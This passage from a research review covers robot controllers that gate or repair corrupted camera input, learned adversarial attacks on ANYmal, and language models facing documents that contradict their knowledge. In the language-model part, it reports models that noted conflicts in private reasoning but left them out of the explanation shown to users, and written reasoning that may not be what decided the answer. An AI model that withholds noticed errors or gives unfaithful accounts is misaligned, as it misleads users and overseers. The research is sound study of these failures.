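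Variance can be high even when the image is clean. When the robot jumps a gap, for example, variance rises in mid-air because the edge has left the camera's view. A rule that closed the gate whenever variance was high could therefore shut out the camera mid-jump. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to set the gate. It uses the variances, the predicted terrain summary and the robot's proprioception to produce a score between 0 and 1. The simulator adds the corruption, so each training image can be labelled 1 if clean or 0 if corrupted. On clean images from jumps and climbs, the gate raised a false alarm 0.4% of the time.

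### An on/off gate with two thresholds

ANYmal's gate could let a map feature through at partial strength. Wang and colleagues rejected this and made their gate either fully open or fully closed. Their teacher had only received a complete terrain summary or none, so a summary at 40% strength would be a new kind of input for the policy.

With a single threshold at 0.5, a score hovering around that value would switch the camera on and off many times a second, so the designers used two thresholds. An open gate closes when the score falls below 0.5, and a closed gate reopens only when the score reaches 0.8. If the score runs 0.9, 0.6, 0.45, 0.6, 0.7, 0.85, the gate closes at the third reading and stays closed until the sixth, even though 0.6 and 0.7 are above 0.5. Engineers call this hysteresis, and many thermostats use it for the same reason.

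Unlike ANYmal's map, the camera image can reach this policy only through the gate, so when the gate is closed, the current image can't affect the robot's next action.

### Most of the gain comes from having a fallback

Wang and colleagues compared three versions of their robot in simulation, under strong corruption. Each figure is the success rate over 100 attempts.

| Terrain | Teacher never practised blind | Teacher practised blind, no gate | Full system |
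|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill slope | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill slope | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Stairs up | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Stairs down | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The version without a gate averages about 85% success, and the full system about 99%. Blind practice therefore accounts for most of the success, and the variance and gate together add 14 points. They matter most on upward stairs and slopes. Without blind practice they don't help, because the robot can't walk once the camera is shut out.

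The version without a gate must have learned, within the network, to ignore corrupted images to some extent, because it trained on such images paired with blind actions. ANYmal's student without a gate seems to have done much the same.

The comparison covers only ground that a robot can cross by feel. Wang and colleagues left out gaps and platforms because severe corruption removes the information a robot needs to jump. Their fallback works on stairs, but they gave the robot none for gaps.

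### Repairing the image

*CAP* (2026) argues that ignoring a damaged camera image wastes information, because the image often still shows part of an edge or a step. Its humanoid robot tries to recover the rest with a world model, a network that keeps a running memory of the robot's situation and predicts its future sensor readings.

A world model usually learns by reconstructing the image it receives. If that image were damaged, the model would learn to reproduce the damage. *CAP* instead trains the world model to turn a damaged image into the clean one that the simulator would have rendered from the same place with the camera level. The model can do this only by combining the undamaged pixels with its memory and the robot's sense of its own movement.

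The training loss adds up three errors. The first two measure how badly the model rebuilds the clean image and the robot's proprioception. The third measures how much the model's forecast, made before an image arrives, differs from its estimate afterwards. Reducing this third error teaches the model to forecast, so it can keep working through short interruptions.

The policy receives 32 numbers from the world model's memory ten times a second, not the repaired picture itself. A separate network that uses only proprioception supplies 16 more numbers fifty times a second. Both sets are always present, and the policy learns how to combine them, so one controller never hands over to another.

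If the camera goes dark on a staircase, the world model may keep predicting stairs after the real ones have ended. To stop the policy from relying too heavily on these forecasts, the designers used feature dropout. During training, they sometimes replaced the 32 numbers with zeros, a noisy copy, or the numbers from a different simulated robot. They did this more often as the images got worse.

There is little evidence that feature dropout helps. In one demonstration, a robot with a covered camera climbed four stairs onto flat ground. It took one unnecessary high step at the top if it had trained with dropout, and two if it hadn't. In the main test under heavy corruption, removing dropout lowered average success only from 97.9% to 97.5%, while removing the world model's training on increasingly noisy images lowered it to 89.2%.

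### Is hard switching as bad as it looks?

The 97.9% success rate is an average over stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles, with images that were heavily corrupted but still contained some information. A hard-switching robot averaged 20.1% in the same test, succeeding on 80.6% of stairs but never on a platform, gap or hurdle.

The *CAP* researchers built this baseline from Zhang and colleagues' idea, but used their own world model. The baseline was trained with only nominal sensor noise, and its switching threshold was set from clean images, so it treated heavy corruption as a camera failure and switched to its blind mode. That mode had been trained only on terrain that a robot can cross without vision. The zeros came from robots reaching a gap and switching to a controller that had never learned to cross one.

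Switching doesn't have to cause this problem. Ren and colleagues trained their blind policy on gaps and hurdles, where it learned to recover by taking a longer step when a foot dropped into a gap. Their switching robot did better on gaps than a single policy trained on the same noise used in the test, though the single policy did better on hurdles. Ren and colleagues think recovering from a missed gap requires a faster reaction than the single policy had learned.

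An appendix to *CAP* reports a fairer comparison. The researchers gave the switching robot the same practice with noisy images and the same training budget, then tuned its threshold on separate trials. In the table below, the first three rows are averages over the four obstacles and a mixed course.

| Condition | Hard switching, matched training | *CAP* |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal images | 98.0% | 99.4% |
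| Light corruption | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| Heavy corruption | 86.3% | 97.6% |
| Camera fully covered, stairs only | 85.0% | 93.8% |

Under heavy corruption, the gap between the designs shrinks from about 78 percentage points to 11, so most of the original gap came from how the researchers trained and tuned the baseline.

The remaining difference is hard to attribute to blending smoothly rather than switching, because the matched robot hardly ever switched. The researchers tried ten thresholds, and tuning selected the highest, which was 16 times the original value. With that setting, the robot spent less than 1% of its time in blind mode. It may have scored lower because it could use only one set of numbers at a time, so it lost the 16-number summary of its own body whenever it used the camera. Removing that summary from the main design lowered its score under heavy corruption to 94.3%, which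 would explain part of the difference.

The choice of threshold supports the argument for repair more directly. Once a robot had trained on noisy images, keeping a damaged image worked better than discarding it. But the tuning trials didn't include a fully covered camera, where a switch should help most, which biased the choice toward a threshold that almost never ignored the camera.

### Rejecting only the damaged part

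The robot in *REDACT* keeps the good parts of an image and drops the rest. Its network divides each depth image into a four-by-six grid of cells and predicts a summary of the whole image from each cell's features. On a clean image, the 24 predictions roughly agree. If a vine hangs across part of the view, the predictions from the cells it covers tend to differ from the others.

The gate measures how far each cell's prediction is from the median of the other 23. If up to 11 of those 23 cells are bad, the median still falls within the range of the good cells' predictions, because the good cells are the majority.

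To set the thresholds, the researchers ran the trained robot in simulation with clean images and the gate switched off. They took one random image from each of about 3,500 episodes and recorded the disagreement at every cell. They then set each cell's threshold so that the disagreement stayed below it in 99% of those images. A clean image should therefore lose only about a quarter of a cell on average (24 × 1%). The method needs no examples of damaged images, whereas Wang and colleagues' gate learned from labelled ones.

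At each step, the network drops the cells above their thresholds and combines the rest. If it flags more than 18 cells, it drops only the worst six, so this robot always keeps some visual input.

The researchers trained the robot only on clean images, then tested it on four kinds of corruption at high severity: stray pixels, general noise, missing patches and a hanging vine. Its success rate averaged 74%. Versions of an older network, each trained on one kind of corruption, averaged 37% on the kinds they hadn't been trained on. Training on one kind sometimes lowered the success rate on another. With stray pixels, the older network succeeded in 9.3% of trials when trained only on clean images, but in 1.9% when trained on vines.

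The gate accounts for only part of the 74%. With the gate off, the same robot averaged about 66% over the four kinds. When the researchers kept the gate but replaced their image network with the older one, the average fell to about 39%. As in Wang and colleagues' results, the gate contributed less than the rest of the system.

The gate also works for only some kinds of damage. The number of flagged cells distinguishes clean images from images with vines or missing patches very well. For general noise it does little better than chance, because noise affects every cell and also the median that the gate compares them with. The robot still succeeded in 93% of trials with such noise, because its image network tolerates noise without the gate's help.

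### Robots that never switch

In *KiVi*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) kept vision and proprioception in separate networks and gave both outputs to the policy, with no gate or detector. They argue that a policy trained this way comes to rely on proprioception because proprioception is less noisy than vision. With its camera covered, their four-legged robot completed all five of its walks, while a version that mixed the two sources early completed none. In tall grass, the robot completed five of five and the early-mixing version three of five. The robot can ignore its camera because of how its network is laid out, and no component reports when it does so.

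Miki and colleagues had suggested that a robot should estimate how uncertain it is about the terrain. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) did this for a newer ANYmal. Its map stores a height and an uncertainty for every point, and the policy receives both. Repeated guesses about a hidden spot don't lower its uncertainty in the map. When the researchers removed or scrambled more of the camera's readings than in training, success didn't drop, perhaps because higher uncertainty in the map made the robot more cautious. With one of its front cameras off, the robot still crossed most terrain but struggled with high obstacles.

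### Total loss and partial damage

When the camera fails completely on stairs or rough ground, an on/off gate with a well-practised blind mode is the safest choice, because the image has nothing left to repair and a closed gate keeps the false input away from the policy. Wang and colleagues' real robot succeeded in all 30 trials on flat ground and stairs with its camera covered. Blending can work here too. The humanoid in *CAP* climbed stairs with its camera covered in all five trials.

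That humanoid then failed all 15 of its covered trials on platforms, gaps and a mixed course. Arbitration can't help when only the distrusted channel has the necessary information. Stopping would be better, but neither design learned to stop. However, a gate gives a clear signal that a separate rule could use to halt the robot before a jump.

A robot with a partly damaged view does better to keep using its camera. With part of its view blocked, the same humanoid succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and crossed every gap. Repair suits noise and other damage spread over the whole image, if the robot has practised with something similar. Rejecting cells suits damage confined to one area, such as a branch in front of the lens, and doesn't require the designer to predict what the damage will look like.

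### Damage that was not in the training

A robot in the field will meet kinds of damage that its designers didn't simulate, and some designs were tested on such damage more thoroughly than others.

| Design | Damage in training | Different damage in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Blocked images, noise, rectangles | Stripes and reflection-like patches, for the gate only | Gate caught 76% of bad images, against 97% for familiar damage |
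| *CAP* | Noise, invalid pixels, blocked patches and edges, whole-image failure | Bright flashes and outdoor vegetation | Successful demonstrations, without success rates |
| *REDACT* | None | Four kinds, in simulation | 74% average success |
| Li and colleagues | Ordinary sensor noise, camera shake | Tall grass, covered camera | 5 out of 5 in each |

The 97.9% in *CAP* doesn't come from such a test, because the corruption was of the same kinds and severity as in training. The success rates in Wang and colleagues' simulation don't either, because the simulation used stronger versions of the same three kinds of corruption that the student had practised with.

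Wang and colleagues' gate missed about a quarter of the unfamiliar bad images, although its scores still ranked nearly all of them below the clean ones. The threshold was wrong for the new damage, and an engineer couldn't have known where to move it without seeing examples. On the real robot, the hardest test was artificial motion blur, which mixes each image with earlier ones. With this blur, success on stairs fell to 60% at half a metre per second and 40% at one metre per second. A blurred image is smooth and may still look like terrain, so it could be harder to reject than a blocked one.

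*REDACT* also tested robots on images that were accurate but unfamiliar. The researchers placed a pillar on each side of a hurdle, leaving the hurdle in plain view. They compared their robot with the one from *REAL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to cross obstacles despite a one-metre blind zone. They had retrained that robot on clean images. Each robot cleared plain hurdles in all five real-world trials. With the pillars in place, the *REDACT* robot again succeeded five times, while the other failed every time. The robots that failed this test tended to steer off course, often into the pillars.

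A gate based on disagreement can't detect a change to the image that moves all 24 predictions in the same direction. The cells still agree with one another, so the gate lets everything through.

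## An attack on the same robot through an estimate it trusts

ANYmal's controller learned when to discount its terrain map, but its designers built no such gate for its orientation estimate. The robot computes this estimate, the tilt and heading of its body, from motion sensors and passes it straight to the controller. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network, an adversary, to make the robot fall, partly by adding errors to the estimate. They attacked the controller that had won the DARPA final and rarely failed in the field. Miki and Lee, who had helped build it, also worked on the attack.

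### What the adversary can change

The adversary reads the same inputs as the controller and can interfere in three ways, fifty times a second.

| Target | Range | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity command | −0.5 to 0.5 m/s forwards and sideways, −0.5 to 0.5 radians per second turning | Hazardous orders from a user or route planner |
| Orientation estimate | Errors of up to 3° in roll, pitch and yaw | Errors in the robot's own estimate |
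| Force on the feet | Up to 15 newtons in either direction | Stumbling and slipping |

The researchers deliberately kept the ranges small. Fifteen newtons is the weight of about 1.5 kg. They chose 3° after comparing the robot's estimate with motion capture, which tracks a body with outside cameras, and finding errors of almost 3° on flat indoor ground. They did not alter the joint sensor readings because modern joint sensors make negligible errors.

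Each signal can also change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error takes at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°.

### The objective and the smoothness penalty

The adversary learns by reinforcement learning. It maximises

expected sum over time of γᵗ × (−alive + aux) − λ × (‖θ₁‖ × ‖θ₂‖ × …)

Here "alive" is 1 at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point for each moment the robot stays up. The factor γ makes later steps count less. The extra reward, aux, guides the search before the first fall:

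aux = c₁g + c₂(ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ × sum over joints of max(0, |τ|/τ_limit − 1)

The value g is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips over. The ω terms measure how fast the body rocks, and the last term counts motor torque (τ) above its limit. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the weight of each part.

Shi and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler approach, rewarding the adversary for lowering the robot's own reward, but the robot stayed on its feet. The adversary learned to make it walk badly instead, because a fall scores zero while bad walking keeps adding penalties.

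The term with λ is the smoothness penalty. Without it, the adversary flips its signals from one extreme to the other, which real estimation errors seldom do. The penalty multiplies together a measure of the size of each layer's weights in the adversary's network. This product is an upper limit on how much the network can amplify a change in its input (its Lipschitz constant). If three layers have sizes 2, 3 and 1.5, the limit is 9, so when no input changes by more than 0.01, no output changes by more than 0.09. A robot's state changes little in a fiftieth of a second, so a low limit keeps the signals smooth.

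Smooth errors of a realistic size can still be very unlikely, because an ordinary estimator's errors aren't timed to do the most harm. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such a failure in normal operation "non-negligible" but don't estimate it.

### How the robot fell

In simulation, false commands and orientation errors together were enough to make ANYmal fall on flat ground. The team then repeated the attack on the real robot without the foot forces, which they couldn't reproduce accurately outside the simulator. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot also lost its balance, and the team stopped the test just before the robot hit the floor. With errors of up to 2°, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot.

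Shi and colleagues don't report how often or how quickly the attack succeeded against this controller. Their rates come from a much simpler blind controller, which they attacked in simulation with pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis. The learned adversary made the robot fall every time, while four standard tests with random pushes produced no falls in 1,000 trials.

They also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics and gave each five minutes to attack the simple controller by joystick. The volunteers could push the robot and override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds in their respective attacks. An adversary under similar conditions, with no joint readings and only five changes a second, needed 1.38 seconds to make it fall.

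After a thousand trials without a fall, a tester could normally say with 95% confidence that random pushes of that kind cause a fall less than about 0.3% of the time. That conclusion would be correct for the simple controller, but the controller would still fall to every attack because the adversary doesn't choose its pushes at random.

### Distrust learned for one channel only

ANYmal's gate acts only on the terrain map, so no component could discount a false orientation. Training with bad maps gave the robot too little protection against this attack, if any.

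A false orientation might even weaken the robot's check on its map. To check the map against its footfalls, the robot uses its tilt to work out how high each foot is. If the tilt is wrong by 3°, a foot half a metre from the centre of the body seems about 2.6 cm higher or lower than it is. The robot could then conclude that an accurate map is wrong.

But when Shi and colleagues allowed only one kind of interference, every attack on this controller failed, including the one on orientation, while any two kinds together succeeded. One successful pair, false commands and forces on the feet, left the robot's sensor readings untouched, so better arbitration between sensors couldn't have been a complete defence. The same method also brought down a simulated robot whose controller plans each movement from a physical model, so the weakness isn't limited to neural networks.

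It is hard to see how a gate for orientation would work. An error of 3° is within the estimator's normal range, so no single reading looks suspicious. The robot also has little to fall back on, because walking by feel depends on knowing which way is down. Newer robots that switch to a blind controller, such as the humanoid trained by Ren and colleagues, have the same problem.

Shi and colleagues chose their errors to resemble natural ones, but an attacker may be able to cause them. *ARMOR* (2025), a study of drones, lists sound waves as a way to tamper with gyroscopes and accelerometers, which robots use to estimate their orientation. Using sound to produce a precisely timed 3° error in a walking robot would be much harder than just disturbing the sensor.

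### Repair and a second attack

Since the robot can't easily detect these errors, the practical alternative is to train it to tolerate them. Shi and colleagues trained the finished controller further, giving each simulated robot a 5% chance of facing the adversary, with all three kinds of interference, instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept the probability low because robots can learn to move too cautiously if the adversary makes them fall too often.

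They then trained new adversaries against the repaired controller. These failed at every error limit tested, up to 5°, in simulation and on the real robot, even while an operator pushed it. The repaired robot also stayed balanced on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance. In ordinary walking over four kinds of terrain, the repair changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s.

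In a demonstration with the simple blind controller, the researchers let an adversary push the robot sideways in one direction only, and the robot fell. They fine-tuned the controller on those pushes, then trained a new adversary that could push either way. The robot fell again, mostly to pushes in the direction the first adversary couldn't use. If the second adversary had kept the first one's limits, it might have failed, and the robot would have looked safe. In a related experiment, two rounds of attack and repair made the robot more resistant on both sides.

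### What a failed attack can prove

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, distinguishes falsification, which looks for one starting point from which a system breaks a stated rule, from verification, which has to show that no such starting point exists. Shi and colleagues use falsification, so a successful search produces a specific failure that engineers can replay and train against. If the search finds no failure, the controller may be safe, but the search may also have been too weak, or the dangerous input may lie outside the limits.

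Their adversary also tends to settle on one strategy per training run. By changing the weights in its reward, they found other failures, such as the body hitting a leg and a knee motor exceeding its torque limit. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that they found every kind of failure.

Later work searches directly for varied failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) chooses each new test of a four-legged robot partly to cover failures unlike those already found. With 30 tests, it found more diverse failures than random testing or an earlier search method, and its model of the results showed two mirror-image failures in sideways speed and turning, the sort of pair that a one-sided attack misses. But the paper describes each test with three numbers, whereas Shi and colleagues' adversary can change its signals at every step.

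### Attacks and repairs since 2024

Two studies from 2025 extend the attack to other inputs. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) altered all 34 body readings sent to a small blind controller for a simulated ANYmal. Their adversary could read the controller's weights. The robot fell in 10 of 30 episodes of up to four seconds, compared with 1 of 30 under random noise with the same size limit. With this simpler controller, false body readings alone could make the robot fall, without false commands or pushes. The altered readings included joint angles, which Shi and colleagues had considered too accurate to be worth attacking.

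Shi and colleagues never attacked the terrain map, so their results don't show whether ANYmal's gate would resist carefully designed map errors. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) included the map in an attack on a humanoid. Their adversary could scale or shift the mapped heights, falsify body readings, and disturb the robot's actions and motors. Training penalized it each time it interfered, so it learned to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the transition from flat ground to stairs. The table gives success rates in simulation.

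| Disturbance during the test | Trained without disturbances | Trained with random disturbances | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

Training with random disturbances barely helped against the learned attack, although both used the same kinds of disturbance with the same limits. The 95.7% is for the type of attack that the robot had trained on, so a new type might be more effective. On the real humanoid, with no attack, training against the adversary raised success from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 55% to 90% on slopes, with 20 trials on each. Training worked less well when the adversary attacked at every step. At high attack strengths, robots trained that way did worse in undisturbed conditions than robots trained with random disturbances.

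A repair can partly carry over to failures outside the training set. *OneSteer* (2026) describes a humanoid that imitates recorded movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on 329 recordings chosen because it was likely to fail on them. They tested it on 110 earlier failures from families of movement left out of the fine-tuning. It succeeded on 48% of these, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on recordings picked at random.

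ANYmal's manufacturer, ANYbotics, has tried to find weak points without an adversary. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, trained a network to predict dangerous events, such as a shin hitting the terrain, and gave the robot more practice in the conditions where the network predicted the most danger. On a real 25 cm step, the robot had 10.7 shin collisions per 100 crossings, compared with 29.0 under a method that chose practice by how fast the robot was improving. But foot scuffs were more frequent, at 29.0 compared with 14.3. As with the one-sided pushes, the robot improved only on the failures its designers had included, and they hadn't counted scuffs as dangerous.

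### Proofs for walking robots

Proofs now exist for very simple walkers. Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026) study a two-legged model in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*. The length and angle of the standing leg, and how fast each is changing, completely describe the model's state. They start with a set of states around the normal stride and compute a region containing every state the walker could reach from that set in one step. If the region fits inside the original set, the walker will stay in the set however many steps it takes.

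The calculation took about 20 seconds. Older methods needed 17.7 minutes and about 36 hours for a similar four-number walker, though the researchers caution that the comparison isn't direct. The researchers' walker has a simple hand-designed controller and no terrain map, whereas ANYmal's controller takes 341 numbers as input at every step and has a memory.

The memory is a separate obstacle because, according to the survey of formal methods, many current tools handle only networks of modest depth in which information flows one way, from input to output. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for proofs that track every reachable state at a few hundred neurons.

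Some researchers settle for a statistical guarantee, which they get by running the robot many times. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out that such a guarantee limits how often failures occur across a range of runs but may not cover the worst case, which is what an adversary looks for.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives a real four-legged robot a route planner, separate from its walking controller, with a safety guarantee that assumes the disturbance to the robot's speed stays within 0.5 m/s. An attack that makes the robot stumble could break that assumption. *SafeMind* (2026) adds a safety rule to the walking controller itself, but its designers say it offers no unconditional guarantee when the robot's estimators fail. A proof against Shi and colleagues' attack would have to cover errors in the orientation estimate.

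## Language models given a document that contradicts what they know

A language model given a document usually has only what it learned in training to check it against. Even without an attacker, the document can mislead the model because someone mistyped a number, a fact went out of date or a search returned a page about the wrong person. The model may then repeat the error even when it would have answered correctly without the document.

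### From ignoring documents to following them

Early tests found the opposite problem, that models could ignore the document and answer from memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer wherever it appeared. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, a model could still answer Germany.

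Counting only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, they calculated a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Across models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the larger ones were more likely to give the original answer they had learned in training instead of the one in the document. Models trained on news questions gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. Longpre and colleagues treated this as a fault, because a model that ignores its documents can't update its answers when facts change.

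Later tests suggested the opposite. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) describes one in which models relied almost entirely on the retrieved passages when their retriever usually found the right text. It also describes a suggestion that models had distrusted the altered passages because swapping one name made the text incoherent. Both explanations fit the odds formula, since a better retriever raises the context prior and a clumsy substitution is evidence against the document.

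### Small errors and weak memories

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models follow a wrong document and whether they keep a wrong answer from memory, because a test with only wrong documents would reward a model for ignoring every document. The researchers wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, then altered the answer in each document by different amounts. Altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. A name like Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

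| Model | Followed the document when only its memory was right | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |

Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often as GPT-4o but followed correct ones just as often, so its advantage can't have come from a general reluctance to use documents.

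All the models followed a wrong document more often when the error was small. In one example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of a drug was 20 mg, while the reference value was 30 mg. It accepted 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but when the document gave 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. A person reading the answer would also be more likely to miss the smaller error.

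Models also followed the document more often when they were unsure of their own answer, but the effect was modest. When the probability a model assigned to its own answer rose by 10 percentage points, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

Wu and colleagues used this signal directly to choose between the model's answer with the document and its answer from memory. They ranked each answer's probability against those of the model's other answers of the same kind, then kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Wrong documents misled it about a third as often as before, but the rate at which it kept a wrong answer from memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

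### What newer models do

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer to each question. When given these documents in a multiple-choice test, the models picked the document's answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the others.

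Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Usually the model adopted the false answer without mentioning the conflict. Sometimes, especially with Gemini and Qwen, it pointed out the conflict but adopted the false answer anyway. In their private reasoning, Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, also noted conflicts that they left out of the explanation shown to the user.

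When Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. The researchers used no system prompt, so a developer's instructions might change these results.

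*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used questions about dated news events and found that instructions can make a large difference. Its ordinary prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they conflicted. GPT-5.1's adoption rate for false passages was 42.7% for events before its training cutoff and 92.0% for events after it, where the model had little memory to compare them with.

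They also tried a prompt that seems safer, which told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain. On the older events, GPT-5.1's adoption rate rose to 74.8%, and the rate for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. A well-written false passage can pass a check for relevance and consistency. The check also made GPT-5.1 abstain on many true passages, lowering its accuracy on them from 92.3% to 62.5%.

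The harm probably came from telling the model to give the passage priority, not from asking it to check. On 902 recent questions, all five models tested adopted the passage's claims even more often when the prompt gave the passage priority without asking for a check. Another prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and gave priority to the model's knowledge. On the older events, it restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost with the checking prompt, and it changed accuracy on true passages by less than a percentage point.

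*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemini, which by default followed nearly every document that contradicted what it knew, but followed only 11.8% when told to use its own knowledge. An instruction about which source to prefer works much like a context prior, and developers may set one without realising it.

### Recall and copying inside the model

When a document contradicts what a language model learned in training, some of the model's components promote the learned answer while others copy the document's answer. Pham Van and Tran cite a 2024 study that traced the model's choice of answer to competition between these two mechanisms, and a 2025 study that found both answers represented inside the model even when it gave only one.

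Researchers can find the heads responsible by replacing one head's output with its output on a different prompt and checking whether the answer changes. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the choice to a small set of "memory heads" and "context heads" in the later layers. Switching off some of these heads changed which source the model relied on, without retraining. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes another study, which fine-tuned models to choose between the two sources and found a single direction in one layer that could be used to continuously adjust how much they relied on each. The paper's own main finding is that copying is easier to induce than recall, which fits the models' tendency to follow documents.

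However, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) points to experiments in which context heads and memory heads swapped roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. A head that seems to favour memory on one set of questions may therefore favour the document on another. Changing several heads together also didn't always produce the sum of their separate effects.

Researchers have also looked mainly at attention heads. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that feed-forward networks remain largely unexamined, although earlier work linked them to recalling facts. Its own search covered conflicts between two facts in a model's memory and found no circuit common to all of them, though the method was fairly coarse. As with ANYmal's gate, nobody has found one component that reliably shows which source the system is using.

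### Which source produced the answer?

The final answer doesn't reliably show whether a model noticed an error in a document, either. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, give the example of a document that repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "no" may have spotted the error, or it may have ignored the document. They use the term context compliance for cases where the document determines the answer even though it contradicts what the model knows.

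Their diagnostic prompt takes the model through five steps:

1. Give the answer that the document supports.
2. Give the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the claim responsible and judge it against established facts.
5. Choose a final answer.

The five steps raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on altered documents from 63.0% to 78.1%. A simple instruction to override the document when it contradicted established facts achieved most of that gain, reaching 73.5%.

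Chen and colleagues then inserted mistakes into the written steps or cut them short. If the steps determine the answer, damaging them should lower accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply only for Gemini, although the steps had also raised the accuracy of three Claude models by 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points. So a Claude model's written account of how it resolved a conflict may not be what decided its answer.

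A weakness of the probe is that the document is already in the model's context at step 2, so the answer the model reports as its own may not be the one it would have given without the document.

### GRACE: one question, four contexts

Pham Van and Tran avoided this problem in GRACE, a benchmark that records each model's answer without any context and then changes only the context. The contexts come from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links, such as one from a book to its author. Each question has four versions of the context: one contains the right answer, one lacks the necessary link, one gives a wrong answer instead, and one contains both right and wrong answers. Because the question and the model's memory stay the same, any change in results must come from the context.

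The test used 675 questions and two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the smaller, older Llama-3.1-8B. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that abstains on every question scores zero. From memory alone, Qwen was right on 43.4% of questions and wrong on 44.6%. The table gives its scores with each context.

| Method | How it answers | Right | Missing | Wrong | Both |
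|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithfulRAG | Uses memory to locate conflicts, then follows the context | 71.4 | 37.9 | −74.1 | 49.6 |
| Plain reader | Reads the context once; may use memory | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| USC | Samples several answers and picks the most consistent | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 |
| Astute RAG | Writes down its own knowledge, then combines it with the context | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
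| GenRead | Writes its own passage and never reads the context | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Methods that followed the context, or let the model choose between the context and its memory, scored 64 to 72 when the context was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. The two memory-first methods, Astute RAG and GenRead, avoided most of the loss from wrong contexts but also lost much or all of the gain from right ones.

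If every context is either right or wrong, and scores follow the theory's straight lines between the measured endpoints, the plain reader would score above zero only if more than about 48% of the contexts were right. Astute RAG would do better than the plain reader until about 65% were right.

Training a model to use signs of conflict did not solve the problem either. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, built TCR, which estimates whether the context fits the question, whether it is factually consistent and whether the model could answer from memory, then gives the model these estimates as extra input. Ye and colleagues reported that misleading contexts overrode the model's answer 29.3 percentage points less often. On GRACE, TCR scored −41.5 on wrong contexts with Llama, compared with −19.1 for the plain reader. But Pham Van and Tran had to retrain TCR on somewhat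 different data because Ye and colleagues had released no trained version, so their copy may have been weaker than the original.

### How contrastive decoding goes wrong

Contrastive decoding changes how a model picks each token. The model scores every possible next token twice, with and without the context, and combines the scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

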